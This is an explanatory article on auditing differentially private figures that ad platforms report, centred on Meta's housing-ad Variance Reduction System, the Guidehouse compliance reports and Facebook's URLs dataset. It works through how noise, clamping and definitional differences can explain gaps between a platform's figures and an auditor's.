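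A platform can hand over its noisy counts from before clamping without weakening privacy, because the guarantee already covers them, including the negative ones. With both versions of Meta's counts, Guidehouse could have measured how much clamping raised coverage.

Exact figures published alongside noisy ones help the auditor check the noise. If an ad had exactly 1,000 impressions, each belonging to one of four groups, and the noisy group counts add up to 1,037, the noise totals +37. The auditor can then judge whether that total is plausible for the stated noise scale. But the exact figures themselves are unprotected, and Near and colleagues' draft advises organizations to assess the privacy risks of such figures separately.

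Platforms also make figures less precise in ways other than differential privacy. When an advertiser uploads a list of people, Meta reports how many it matched to accounts only as a range, for privacy reasons. Imana and colleagues had to use the midpoint of the range to estimate how many people in each group their ads could reach. A disclosure that covered only random noise would leave out these ranges.

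### What Meta's noise protects

Imana and colleagues question whether Meta's noise protects anything that needs protection. Meta gives the counts to the reviewer, not to advertisers, and the reviewer presumably works under strict legal terms that forbid re-identifying anyone. BISG is also public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can estimate that person's race without Meta's counts.

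Meta's explanations are brief. Timmaraju and colleagues mention "various common issues such as privacy attacks" and cite a survey of them. In a separate technical report, which Imana and colleagues quote, Meta says the purpose is to "prevent reidentification" of people's estimated race.

The objection about BISG is right about the label, because noise in a count cannot hide an estimate that anyone can make from a name and an address. But an exact count could reveal that a particular person saw a particular ad, which BISG cannot. Imana and colleagues built the audiences for their test ads from North Carolina voter records, and another advertiser could upload a list with only one person whom BISG would label Hispanic. An exact Hispanic count of 3 would then mean that this person saw the ad three times. The attacker would need both the list and the reviewer's table, so this would require a leak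 or an advertiser working with someone at the reviewer.

The link between a person and an ad seems worth some protection, though less against one reviewer under contract than against the public. Ads can be revealing because platforms show them partly to people they expect to respond. Someone who keeps seeing ads for small apartments in another city may be planning to leave a job or a partner. Cummings and colleagues note that computational advertising treats impressions as public and only conversions, such as purchases, as sensitive. But they are discussing model training, and a neighbor or an employer can't easily look up which ads a person has seen.

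Even so, Meta's noise may not protect the link very well. If Meta tells the advertiser the exact number of impressions, anyone who has that number and knows how often everyone except Ana saw the ad can tell whether she saw it, however much noise Meta adds to the group counts.

The noise makes more sense if the recipient is Meta's own ad system. Timmaraju and colleagues designed the Variance Reduction System for cases where the model might not have access to individual users' groups. If the separate tool that estimates race returned exact totals after every impression, Ana's label could be inferred from which group's count rose when she saw the ad. Reporting totals in batches and adding noise to them makes this much harder.

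They help prevent the fairness system from attaching a race label to Ana's profile as a side effect. A label that Meta never stores is safer from insiders and from governments that demand existing data, both of which Cummings and colleagues list among the threats to consider. Meta could still learn Ana's label deliberately, since it has her surname and area and could run BISG on her at any time.

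Meta therefore has a reasonable case for adding noise to the counts that steer the bids, but a weaker one for adding it to the reviewer's table. The tool that estimates race could in principle send exact totals to the reviewer without showing them to the ad system, and neither of Meta's brief explanations rules this out.

### Standards, registries and labels

An auditor can use NIST's final guidelines of March 2025 to turn "we use differential privacy" into questions about units, parameters and trust. NIST says they differ from the draft mainly in their more precise language. The draft covers the statistical bias caused by changing negative counts to zero, but its threat models concern harm to the people in the data, not false figures. NIST also describes the draft as a first step toward standards that would allow certification, so a platform that follows the guidelines has not passed a test.

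Calls to publish epsilon have had some effect. Desfontaines's main list includes only deployments with public parameters and a public unit of privacy, and he lists the others at the end. An auditor can use the list to compare a platform's disclosure with other companies'. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that the list omits several factors crucial to fully understanding a deployment.

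A registry can collect more information. Altman and colleagues propose fields for nearly everything in the table above, and sort entries into three tiers by how much they disclose. The privacy unit and parameters belong to the second tier. Trust assumptions, exact figures, the method for adding up epsilons, and any processing done after noise is added appear only in the third, so an entry can reach the second tier without much of what an auditor needs. The field for trust assumptions covers people who may access the data or the results, but no field covers who might falsify them.

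The proposal also acknowledges that the registry would verify little. Every entry rests on some form of attestation, and the organizers do not plan to review code. An entry can be labeled "Verified" if two editors confirm its claims against documents or in an interview with a representative of the organization. An auditor could learn from the label what the company has committed itself to, which is useful if its figures later don't match those commitments, but not whether the system works as described.

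OpenDP aims its existing registry particularly at practitioners deploying differential privacy. The prototype covered 21 real-world deployments. Howarth, a scientist at NIST, presented a timeline for the agency to launch its own registry around August 2026, but NIST does not appear to have announced a launch.

Privacy labels, such as the short notices in app stores about what data an app collects, can help someone decide whether to install an app. They are of almost no use to an auditor checking a particular figure, because they do not give the scale of the noise in it.

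### A model statement

The following statement covers the whole checklist for a report on housing ads. The platform is imaginary and the numbers are invented.

1. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement receives the counts for each ad. The public receives only the coverage percentages.
2. We assume that someone at the reviewer, or an employee outside our race-estimation team, might know every other viewer of an ad.
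3. We protect whether a given person saw a given ad. We do not treat estimated race as a secret in itself.
4. The unit of privacy is all of one person's impressions of one ad. We count at most five and drop the rest.
5. For the report, we add Laplace noise with a scale of 10 to each group's count, once per ad. The sensitivity is 5, and ε is 0.5 for the sex counts and 0.5 for the race counts. Delta is zero throughout.
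6. For adjusting bids, we add separate Laplace noise with a scale of 10 to each group's hourly count. For each impression, ε is 0.1 for sex and 0.1 for race.
7. The total is at most ε = 2 per person per ad. We do not limit the number of ads, so someone who saw 30 housing ads has a worst-case total of 60.
8. After adding noise, we replace negative counts with zero. The reviewer receives the counts from before and after this step.
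9. The number of ads, their dates and the eligible shares contain no noise. Advertisers, but not the reviewer, receive exact impression totals, and our guarantee does not cover what those totals reveal.
10. Our staff could falsify the event logs, the group labels, the noise or the list of ads. We keep records of all four for two years, and an examiner whom the regulator chooses can inspect them.

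## Calculating how large a gap the noise can explain

An auditor could use a statement like this one to calculate how far noise is likely to move any figure in the report. Meta has not published the numbers needed to do this for its own ads. An auditor can still work out what noise settings would be needed to explain a given gap. The settings matter much less for averages over many ads.

### The standard deviation of the noise

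Laplace noise with scale b has the density (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b). Its mean is zero, so its statistical variance is the average value of y²:

∫ y² · (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b) dy = (1/b) · ∫₀^∞ y² · e^(−y/b) dy = (1/b) · 2b³ = 2b².

The standard deviation is the square root of this, √2 · b. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, so

standard deviation = √2 · Δ/ε.

For a count with sensitivity 1, that is 1.4 impressions at ε = 1 and 14.1 impressions at ε = 0.1.

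Meta adds noise to each batch of impressions and sums the results. Suppose two batches have noise n₁ and n₂. The square of the total noise is n₁² + n₂² + 2n₁n₂. If the draws are independent and have mean zero, the last term averages to zero, so the statistical variances simply add up. For N batches the statistical variance is N times that of one batch, and

standard deviation of the total = √(2N) · Δ/ε.

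Timmaraju and colleagues give the same factor of N. They accept the extra noise because impressions arrive in a stream. Recounting all of an ad's impressions at every update would weaken privacy, so the system counts them in batches, each impression only once.

Adding noise to every batch makes accuracy improve more slowly as an ad gets more impressions. The error as a share of the ad's N impressions falls in proportion to 1/√N, whereas it would fall in proportion to 1/N if the platform added noise only once, to the final count.

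### An eight-point gap

Suppose an ad had 1,000 impressions, which the platform processed in 20 batches of 50. The platform reports that 20% of the impressions went to Hispanic users, while the auditor's figure is 12%, a gap of 8 percentage points, or 80 impressions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the total and the auditor's figure are exact, so the only noise is in the platform's count of Hispanic users.

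At ε = 1 per batch, the noise has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 impressions (0.6 points). At ε = 0.1 it is ten times as large, about 63 impressions (6.3 points). The table also gives results for adding noise only once and for using 100 batches of 10.

| Epsilon per batch | Batches | Standard deviation (points) | 8-point gap in standard deviations | Chance of noise at least this large |
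|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 57 | Practically zero |
| 1 | 20 | 0.63 | 12.6 | Less than 1 in a billion billion |
| 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 5.7 | About 1 in 20 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5.7 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6.3 | 1.3 | About 1 in 5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | More than 1 in 2 |

With 20 batches, the same gap is strong evidence against the platform at ε = 1 but unremarkable at ε = 0.1, so an auditor who does not know ε cannot tell how to interpret it. The number of batches matters almost as much. At ε = 0.1, a platform could easily attribute the gap to noise if it used 20 batches, but would have difficulty doing so if it added noise only once.

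The table gives two very different probabilities for a gap of 5.7 standard deviations. They differ because a single Laplace draw produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does, while a sum of many draws comes close to a bell curve. For a single draw, the auditor should use the exact probability of noise at least as large as g, which is e^(−gε/Δ).

The type of noise also matters. Timmaraju and colleagues mention both Laplace and Gaussian noise. Their formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 48 impressions per batch when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Over 20 batches, that comes to about 22 points, more than three times as much as with Laplace noise.

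If the platform divides by a noisy total instead of an exact one, the error changes only slightly. With four groups and a group share of 20%, the error falls from 6.3 points to about 5.5, because noise that raises the group's count also raises the total.

An auditor who has not been told epsilon can turn the calculation around. If two standard deviations is the most that noise can reasonably explain, the largest epsilon that would excuse the gap is

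ε = 2 · √(2N) · Δ / gap = 2 · √40 / 80 ≈ 0.16.

The auditor can then tell the platform that noise is a reasonable explanation only if epsilon was about 0.16 per batch or lower. A platform that still blames the noise is claiming that epsilon was in this range, and that claim must also fit the gaps in its other ads. If epsilon was 0.16, for example, only about one in 20 ads of this size should have a gap of 8 points or more.

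The auditor also has to count the ads that showed no problem. At ε = 0.1, noise alone would produce gaps of at least 8 points in about 80 of 400 such ads. If the auditor picked the ad with the largest gap and calculated the probability of that gap as if no other ads had been tested, ordinary noise would look suspicious.

### Averaging over many ads

If the auditor averages the gaps for 400 ads like this one, keeping the plus and minus signs, and the noise is independent from ad to ad with mean zero, the standard deviation of the average is √400, or 20, times smaller than for a single ad. At ε = 0.1 it falls from 6.3 points to about 0.3. An average gap of 8 points would be 25 standard deviations, and even an average gap of 1 point would be more than three. Noise of this kind cannot plausibly explain a consistent skew of even 1 point at ε = 0.1, though it could easily explain the gap for the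 single ad.

A simpler test doesn't require knowing epsilon. Laplace and Gaussian noise are symmetric, so if noise alone causes the gaps, each one is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large the noise is. Of 400 gaps, about 200 should be positive, give or take 20. If 260 are positive, something other than symmetric noise is affecting them. The test is useful even with few ads, because the chance that noise would push all of ten gaps in the same direction is 1 in 512.

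Both tests require the auditor to compare the same signed quantity each time, such as the Hispanic share of impressions. They also require the platform to draw new noise for every ad. If it used the same draw for all 400 ads, the noise would shift every gap in the same direction, and averaging would not remove it.

### Noise that does not average out

Even if the noise has mean zero, it can bias a published figure in Meta's system in three ways.

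**Absolute values.** Delivery variance measures the size of a skew but not its direction, so noise can only raise the reported variance of a perfectly balanced ad. With ε = 0.1 and only two groups, Hispanic users and everyone else, the 1,000-impression ad will have an average reported variance of 5.0% if it is perfectly balanced. A true variance of 5% will be reported as 6.5% on average, 10% as 10.3%, and 20% as 20.0%. The effect disappears for large skews because noise rarely reverses their direction, so upward and downward errors cancel.

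Averaging the delivery variance of 400 balanced ads would therefore give about 5%, not zero. This makes the platform look worse, so if a platform consistently reports lower delivery variance than the auditor does, absolute values cannot be the reason.

**Clamping**, or replacing negative counts with zero, raises small counts on average, and the size of the effect depends on when the platform does it. Suppose the ad had 20 impressions in one group, one in each of 20 batches, again at ε = 0.1. If the platform clamps only the final total, the reported count will average about 36. If it clamps each batch before adding them up, the reported count will average about 110.

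If the group makes up 12% of the eligible audience, its true share of 2% is 10 points below that. The reported share averages 3.6% if only the total is clamped, but 11% if every batch is clamped, which leaves an apparent shortfall of only about 1 point. Averaging over more ads would not correct this error. At ε = 1, clamping the total would make almost no difference, because 20 impressions is then about three standard deviations above zero.

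Guidehouse describes clamping as a lower limit on each group's count for an ad. Since Meta adds noise daily for the compliance figures, an auditor should ask whether Meta applies the limit to each day's count or only to the total.

Meta's controller receives only the direction of an ad's imbalance, not its size. Suppose the rest of the auction tends to favor white users, and an ad's delivery is 2 points out of balance in their favor. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the controller will get the direction wrong about 38% of the time. If it adjusts bids equally strongly in both directions, the wrong adjustments will cancel many of the right ones, leaving on average only about a quarter of the correction it would make without noise.

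Many such ads would keep more of the skew that the auction gave them, and that skew would be in the same direction each time. So symmetric measurement noise would lead to a consistent skew in delivery. Meta could truthfully say that noise had kept its system from removing the skew, but the auction would have created the skew.

Running the ad for longer may also help less than expected. The running count keeps the noise from earlier batches, so one unlucky draw can distort the controller's decisions for many impressions. The noise in the controller's training is less of a concern because, as Timmaraju and colleagues point out, noise with mean zero leaves the expected reward unchanged.

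### Guidehouse's experiment

These effects partly offset one another, so their combined size is hard to predict from theory, but Guidehouse measured it in a synthetic-data test for its fifth report. It averaged each ad's delivery variance over Meta's 30 runs, each with new noise, and compared the average with its own noise-free calculation. All of the figures are for estimated race.

| Synthetic ads | Measure | With noise | Without noise | Difference (points) | Range of coverage over 30 runs |
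|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Average delivery variance | 6.37% | 6.41% | −0.04 | |
| At least 300 impressions | Coverage at 5% | 54.06% | 53.48% | +0.58 | 53.87% to 54.30% |
| At least 300 impressions | Coverage at 10% | 78.61% | 78.05% | +0.56 | 78.35% to 78.84% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Average delivery variance | 6.24% | 6.24% | 0.00 | |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Coverage at 5% | 56.80% | 56.62% | +0.18 | 56.44% to 57.16% |
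| More than 1,000 impressions | Coverage at 10% | 78.51% | 78.27% | +0.24 | 78.33% to 78.76% |

Results for individual ads changed far more between runs than the averages did. The delivery variance of the least stable ad ranged from 3.12% to 14.07% over the 30 runs, even though the underlying impressions were the same each time. The most stable ad's variance stayed between 8.25% and 8.29%.

The differences in coverage were small but mostly not due to chance. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage was higher with noise in all 30 runs at both thresholds, which slightly favored Meta.

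Meta's real ads in the same period met all eight coverage targets. The smallest margin was 3.4 points, for sex, which appears to have had no privacy noise in the report. For estimated race, the smallest margin was 3.7 points, more than six times the largest difference in the experiment. If noise affected the real ads about as much as the synthetic ones, Meta would also have met the targets without the noise.

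That is a reasonable assumption but not a certain one. Guidehouse modeled the synthetic ads' delivery variance on figures Meta had reported earlier, but the effect of noise also depends on how many impressions each ad has in each group. Its earlier experiments show how much the data can matter:

| Report | Average delivery variance with noise | Without noise | Change in coverage at 5% (points) | Change in coverage at 10% (points) | Widest range for one ad |
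|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, June 2023 | 6.7% | 5.0% | −21.3 | −10.7 | 2.9% to 26.3% |
| Second, October 2023 | 6.2% | 6.1% | −2.6 | −0.8 | 7.35% to 9.38% |
| Third, March 2024 (at least 300 impressions) | 5.63% | 5.61% | −1.33 | −0.96 | 1.56% to 10.79% |
| Fifth, October 2024 (at least 300 impressions) | 6.37% | 6.41% | +0.58 | +0.56 | 3.12% to 14.07% |

The most likely reason for the very large effect in Guidehouse's first report is that the test used only about 10,000 synthetic users, compared with a million in the second and 10 million in the fifth. The same amount of noise has a larger effect on smaller counts. The effect was also larger because 31% of the ads in the first test were within one point of the 5% threshold, where a little noise can turn a pass into a fail.

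Meta's margins were also smaller in some periods. In Guidehouse's third report, Meta met its targets for estimated race by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The noise in that experiment lowered coverage by 0.09 to 1.33 points. If the noise had instead raised coverage by the same amounts, Meta would still have met every target without it, but in the closest case by only about a quarter of a point.

### Meta's argument that noise counts against it

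In the first experiment, noise changed coverage by far more than the 2.4 to 5.9 points by which Meta had exceeded its race targets. Whether Meta had complied therefore depended on whether the noise raised or lowered coverage. Meta argued that noise on average raises delivery variance and lowers coverage, so it could only have made the targets harder to meet.

The mathematical part of the argument concerns the effect of absolute values. Meta explained that noise matters most when the eligible and delivered shares are close together.

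Meta also ran a test with 100 rounds of noise on synthetic data and a sample of its real housing ads. It first added noise to the eligible and delivered counts and calculated each ad's delivery variance. It then treated these noisy results as the truth, added noise again, and measured the change. On average, delivery variance rose and coverage fell.

This is decent evidence that noise raises delivery variance, but weaker evidence about coverage, because the starting figures already contained noise from the first round. If many ads truly had a delivery variance just over 5%, the first round would push a lot of them below the threshold, and adding a second round to those noisy figures might not reveal this. Comparing noisy figures with exact ones would have answered the question directly, but only Meta could have done that for real ads.

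Guidehouse found two situations in which noise might raise coverage. Its second report describes one, in which more ads lie just above a threshold than just below it. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and 100 ads have a true delivery variance slightly above it and 50 have one slightly below. If noise moves a fifth of each group across the threshold, 20 failing ads pass and 10 passing ads fail, so 10 more ads pass than should. This can happen even if noise raises delivery variance on average.

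Guidehouse checked Meta's real ads and found more just below each threshold than just above. It concluded that noise would either lower coverage or leave it unchanged. But the figures it checked already contained noise, so they show only roughly where the ads would have been without the noise.

The other situation, which Guidehouse identified in its fifth report, arises when many ads in a dataset have low impression counts, so that clamping lowers their delivery variance. Coverage leaves out ads with fewer than 300 impressions, but an ad with more impressions can still have very few in one group. Clamping may therefore explain why coverage rose in the fifth experiment after falling in the earlier ones. Finding more real ads just below the thresholds does not rule out this effect, so Guidehouse's conclusion about the direction of the noise is stronger than its evidence.

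### A difference that noise does not explain well

In the first experiment, Meta used the noise to explain why its counts of synthetic users in each race group differed from Guidehouse's. Meta's average over 30 runs had 21 more white users and 18 more Hispanic users than Guidehouse's count, but 17 fewer African American users and 22 fewer in the "other" group. Guidehouse accepted the explanation.

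The total is a reason to doubt that noise explains the gap. If each group's noise were independent, errors of about 20 in each of four groups would typically leave the total off by about 20 · √4, or 40, but it was off by only 0.3. We would expect such a small difference if Meta and Guidehouse had put some of the same users into different groups, since that would not change the total.

The other experiments show the same pattern. In the second, the largest group difference was about 8,000 users out of a million, while the total was off by 2.5. Meta traced these differences partly to how each side had prepared the census data. In the fifth, the largest group difference was 535 users and the total was off by 0.24, and Guidehouse again attributed the differences to Meta's noisy race estimation. Noise could produce this pattern if Meta drew the noise so that it nearly canceled out across groups,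 but Timmaraju and colleagues describe no such feature.

The differences in the fifth experiment were far too small to affect compliance. Still, a reviewer can make this check in a minute without knowing epsilon.

### Single ads and company-wide figures

For a single ad, noise can explain the entire gap. The least stable ad in Guidehouse's fifth experiment would have met both thresholds in some runs and neither in others. If an auditor bought such an ad and found a delivery variance of 14%, a reported value of 3% would not show that Meta had done anything wrong. For the most stable ad, even a gap of one percentage point would have needed another explanation. An auditor therefore has to do the calculation separately for each ad, using that ad's number of batches.

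Coverage is much steadier, because the ads that noise pushes above a threshold partly cancel out those it pushes below it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 ads are so close to a threshold that noise gives each an even chance of passing. The number that pass has a standard deviation of √(1,000 · ¼), or about 16 ads, which is 0.16 percentage points of coverage. Even if all 10,000 ads were that close, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points. This limit holds for any epsilon and any number of batches, as long as the noise is independent from ad to ad.

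Random scatter therefore can't explain a gap of several points in coverage over thousands of ads. Absolute values, clamping and ads bunched near a threshold could still explain it, because they can shift the expected coverage, as happened in the first experiment, where coverage fell by 21 points. To measure that shift for real ads, an auditor would need the ads' exact counts, or at least a synthetic test in which the ads have as many impressions in each group as the real ones.

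## Finding the cause when the figures disagree

Noise is only one reason an auditor's figure might differ from a platform's. The two sides may have counted different events or sorted the same people into different groups, and either may have made a mistake. To find out whether the platform misreported anything, an auditor has to estimate how much each cause contributed to the gap.

### The gap as a sum

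Suppose a platform reports that a housing ad underserved Black users by 2 percentage points, meaning that their share of the ad's impressions was 2 points below their share of the eligible audience. An auditor who bought the ad gets 10 points. The gap of 8 points is the sum of six terms, each of which can be positive or negative:

gap = misreporting or bias + privacy noise + sampling error + difference in definition + error in estimated race + auditor's error.

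Here the auditor compares two figures for the same ad to look for misreporting. If the auditor instead compared an ad's delivery with what the platform promised, the same term would represent bias, because the ad might really have reached the wrong mix of people.

| Term | Example | Over many ads |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or bias | The platform moves impressions from one group's count to another's | Usually keeps one direction |
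| Privacy noise | The platform adds a random amount to each group's count | Averages out, except for effects such as clamping |
| Sampling error | The platform estimates the eligible audience from 6,000 users | Averages out |
| Difference in definition | One side counts impressions and the other counts people | Usually keeps one direction |
| Error in estimated race | The surname method labels a Black user as white | Usually keeps one direction |
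| Auditor's error | The platform finds accounts for fewer of the Black people on the auditor's list | Can do either |

The auditor can set limits on some of these terms. Suppose sampling could account for up to 1.3 points of the gap, definitions for 1 point, errors in estimated race for 1.5 and the auditor's own error for 2. Even if all four were in the same direction, they would explain 5.8 points, leaving 2.2 for noise or misreporting. If the ad had 1,000 impressions in 20 batches and ε was 1 per batch, the noise would be that large in only about one ad in 2,000. At ε = 0.1, noise that large would be common.

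If the platform has not disclosed the noise scale, an auditor cannot tell noise from misreporting with a single comparison, because any gap is plausible under some scale. Under Laplace noise with scale b, a gap of size g has density (1/2b) · e^(−g/b), which is highest when b = g. Noise with that scale is at least as large as g with probability e^(−1), or 37%. The platform can therefore attribute a gap of 2 points or 20 points to noise by claiming a scale equal to the gap.

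### Errors on the auditor's side

An auditor's own uncertainty can be as large as the noise. The test ads that Imana and colleagues ran on Meta for their 2025 study show where this uncertainty comes from.

Meta's Variance Reduction System appears to switch on automatically when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. The researchers bought pairs of identical ads that weren't for housing and declared one ad in each pair as housing. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare those and might have rejected the undeclared ones. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the average ad received about 1,500 impressions. They tested every ad three times for sex and three times for race, which made 36 pairs.

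The two ads in a pair went to different audiences so they would not compete with each other. But other advertisers may have bid more for one audience than for the other, which could also have changed who saw the ads. Repeating each test on three sets of audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Race was harder to measure because Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and media market of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. North Carolina's voter records do list race, so the researchers divided the state's media markets into two sets and uploaded only Black voters from one set and only white voters from the other. The viewer's market then revealed their race. If people in some markets respond differently to an ad for reasons unrelated to race, this method makes the difference look racial. Earlier studies checked for that by swapping the two sets of markets and running every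 ad again. Imana and colleagues skipped the swap, which would have doubled their costs, because the earlier studies had found similar results both ways.

Voter records and Meta's surname method will also give different races for some people. Suppose 43 of 100 impressions go to voters listed as Black and 57 to voters listed as white, and Meta's method labels 30% of the Black voters as white and 5% of the white voters as Black. The auditor would count 43 impressions to Black users and Meta would count about 33, a gap of about 10 points even without any noise or misreporting.

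Matching names to accounts can also make the figures disagree. Each list contained 30,000 people, half Black and half white, but Meta could find accounts for only some of them. The researchers estimated that the matched users were 43% Black and 57% white. If they had assumed that this audience was still evenly split, an ad delivered in proportion to its actual makeup would have seemed to underserve Black users by 7 percentage points.

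Even the 43% is uncertain, because it comes from the midpoints of Meta's ranges for the size of each matched audience. Suppose Meta reports that it matched 6,000 to 7,000 Black voters and 8,000 to 9,500 white voters. The midpoints give a Black share of 43%, but the true share could be from 39% to 47%.

Imana and colleagues also needed the eligible shares that Meta's system aims for, which outsiders cannot observe. They estimated them from the average delivery of all the ads they had run with the system on, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and acknowledged that this assumes the system works. If the system had consistently made the Black share of delivery 5 percentage points too low, the average would have been too low by the same amount and the ads would still have looked balanced. The average is reassuringly close to the 43% from the matching, which comes from different data. But the two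 need not agree, because the matching counts people, whereas the eligible shares give more weight to people who see more ads.

Most of these errors affect both ads in a pair about equally, so the study is much better evidence of what the system changes than of whether an ad meets a 5% or 10% threshold. Without the system, delivery variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. If the system had no effect, the chance of variance falling in every pair would be about one in 260,000. There was less to correct for sex, because variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

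But on average, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. It seemed much less effective for employment and credit ads, to which Meta had voluntarily extended it. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as an employment or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system.

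Imana and colleagues could not see the rows for their ads in Meta's compliance data, so they did not compare their ads with those rows. Their study produced no discrepancy for Meta to explain.

### Five tests, starting with the cheapest

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | An accident, such as one unlucky noise draw | Any error that recurs | About $20 per ad, or a loss of privacy |
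| Check the signs | Symmetric noise and sampling error | Misreporting, definitions, race errors, clamping | Almost nothing after the repeats |
| Increase the volume | Noise as the cause of a large gap | Anything that grows with volume, such as missing data | A larger ad budget |
| Feed in known inputs | Mistakes in the platform's method | Different treatment of real data | The platform's cooperation |
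| Compare with a third source | An error that both figures share | Differences in the third source's definitions | A panel, or another published report |

**Repeating the measurement.** Running the ad again produces new impressions with new noise. If the noise in one run has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, averaging ten runs reduces it to 2 points, and averaging 40 runs reduces it to 1 point. Forty runs would cost $800 at the budget of the 2025 study. The auditor should use a new audience each time, partly because each further ad weakens the privacy of anyone who sees it.

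If an auditor asks the platform to release the figure for the same ad again, the platform may return the stored figure, which teaches the auditor nothing. If it draws fresh noise instead, each release weakens the privacy protection. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, a guide for researchers who use one of its datasets, gives this loss of privacy as the reason for turning down many requests for additional summary statistics. The reason is legitimate, so an auditor should decide early which figures are worth the loss.

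The auditor can also use the repeated runs for the sign test described earlier. The auditor should fix the number of runs in advance, because anyone who keeps going until the signs look lopsided will eventually find a pattern in pure noise.

Buying more impressions helps distinguish noise from misreporting. If an ad has 16,000 impressions instead of 1,000, again in batches of 50, the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1 falls from 6.3 points to 1.6. If the platform has overstated a group's share by 8 points, the gap will stay at about 8 points, which is now five standard deviations. At the 2025 study's prices, this larger ad would cost about $210.

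Noise becomes negligible when totals are large enough. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) added up engagement with news links by month and found totals more than 100,000 times as large as the noise in them. They studied only the most viewed 1% of websites, partly because noise would have swamped the figures for less popular ones.

**A reviewer can feed in known inputs.** Guidehouse did this with its synthetic users, but Meta knew they were a test. A reviewer could instead buy ordinary ads, aim them at lists whose makeup it knows, and identify the ads only after the platform has delivered its table of results. That would give the platform little opportunity to treat them differently.

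Engineers also use known inputs to test differential privacy software, but mainly to look for privacy leaks. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) warn in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that such tests can uncover violations of the guarantee but cannot prove that a system is private. The tests also don't check that the inputs are complete, so a system that silently left out half its users could pass them all.

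**Comparing with a third source** can reveal an error that affects both the auditor's figure and the platform's. An advertiser's figures come from the platform's reports, so if the platform fails to log some impressions, the advertiser's figures and the platform's may both omit them.

An independent panel avoids this problem. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used data from 1,315 people who agreed to share what appeared in their Facebook feeds. Facebook's report for the same three months ranked websites by how many people saw them, while The Markup counted how often sites appeared and found that many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news. Both results can be right, because a site can appear often to relatively few people.

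Panels are also small. If 10% of 1,315 randomly chosen people saw a site, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points. And the platform may try to stop the collection. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were gathering political ads through a browser extension, and called the collection "unauthorized scraping".

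### Facebook's URLs dataset

In 2021, a comparison with another source revealed a very large error in data that Facebook (now Meta) had given to researchers. The data contained privacy noise, and Facebook had disclosed far more about that noise than Meta later did for housing ads.

The project began in April 2018, when academic organizations and foundations arranged with Facebook to give researchers data on how social media affects elections and democracy. Social Science One, a research consortium, ran it with Facebook. According to Kifer and colleagues, the partners first planned to use an older privacy method and switched to differential privacy after experts objected that the older one gave no substantive guarantee.

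The dataset came out in February 2020. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020) reproduces the announcement, which described more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses, or URLs. The numbers are counts of how many people viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to each link, broken down by month, country, age and sex. Counts for US users are also broken down by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed. The dataset later grew to over 40 trillion values, according to *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022).

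Facebook added Laplace noise with a scale of 5 to each link's number of public shares and included the link if the result was more than 100. It then added Gaussian noise to every count of user actions. The unit of privacy was one action, such as one person viewing one link. Kifer and colleagues, some of whom advised Facebook on the release, say Facebook used enough noise to give 99% of users protection close to a guarantee covering all of a person's actions. People view far more links than they share, so views needed more noise. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) gives the published standard deviations as 2,228 for views and 14 for shares.

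Facebook also left negative counts in the data, which avoided the bias that clamping causes. Researchers could calculate how much uncertainty the noise added to any total, and Evans and King developed ways to correct statistical analyses for the noise.

Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, reported a 95% interval for the noise in each total, as users of such data should. They put US views of links to Fox News between 22.2 and 22.3 billion, and of links to the *New York Times* between 21.1 and 21.2 billion. The intervals are less than 1% wide, but the data left out about half of Facebook's US users.

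### How the error came to light

The missing users were those whose political leaning Facebook could not estimate. Alba (2021) reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone. Data from other countries did not appear to be affected.

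Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the problem. In August 2021, Facebook published its first report on the most widely viewed content in US feeds. Giglietto compared it with the researchers' dataset, found that the two did not match, and told the company. In September, Facebook apologized to the researchers and blamed a "technical error".

Comparing the two sources took care because they count different things. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* distinguishes views from viewers: someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but one viewer. The researchers' dataset counts each person only once per link, so its "views" are closer to the report's viewers. Comparing them with the report's views could produce a large gap through definitions alone. The dataset's FAQ discourages comparisons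 with other sources for reasons like this, and says Meta knows of none that would lead to valid conclusions. That advice is sensible for estimating an exact count, but a comparison can also reveal a serious problem.

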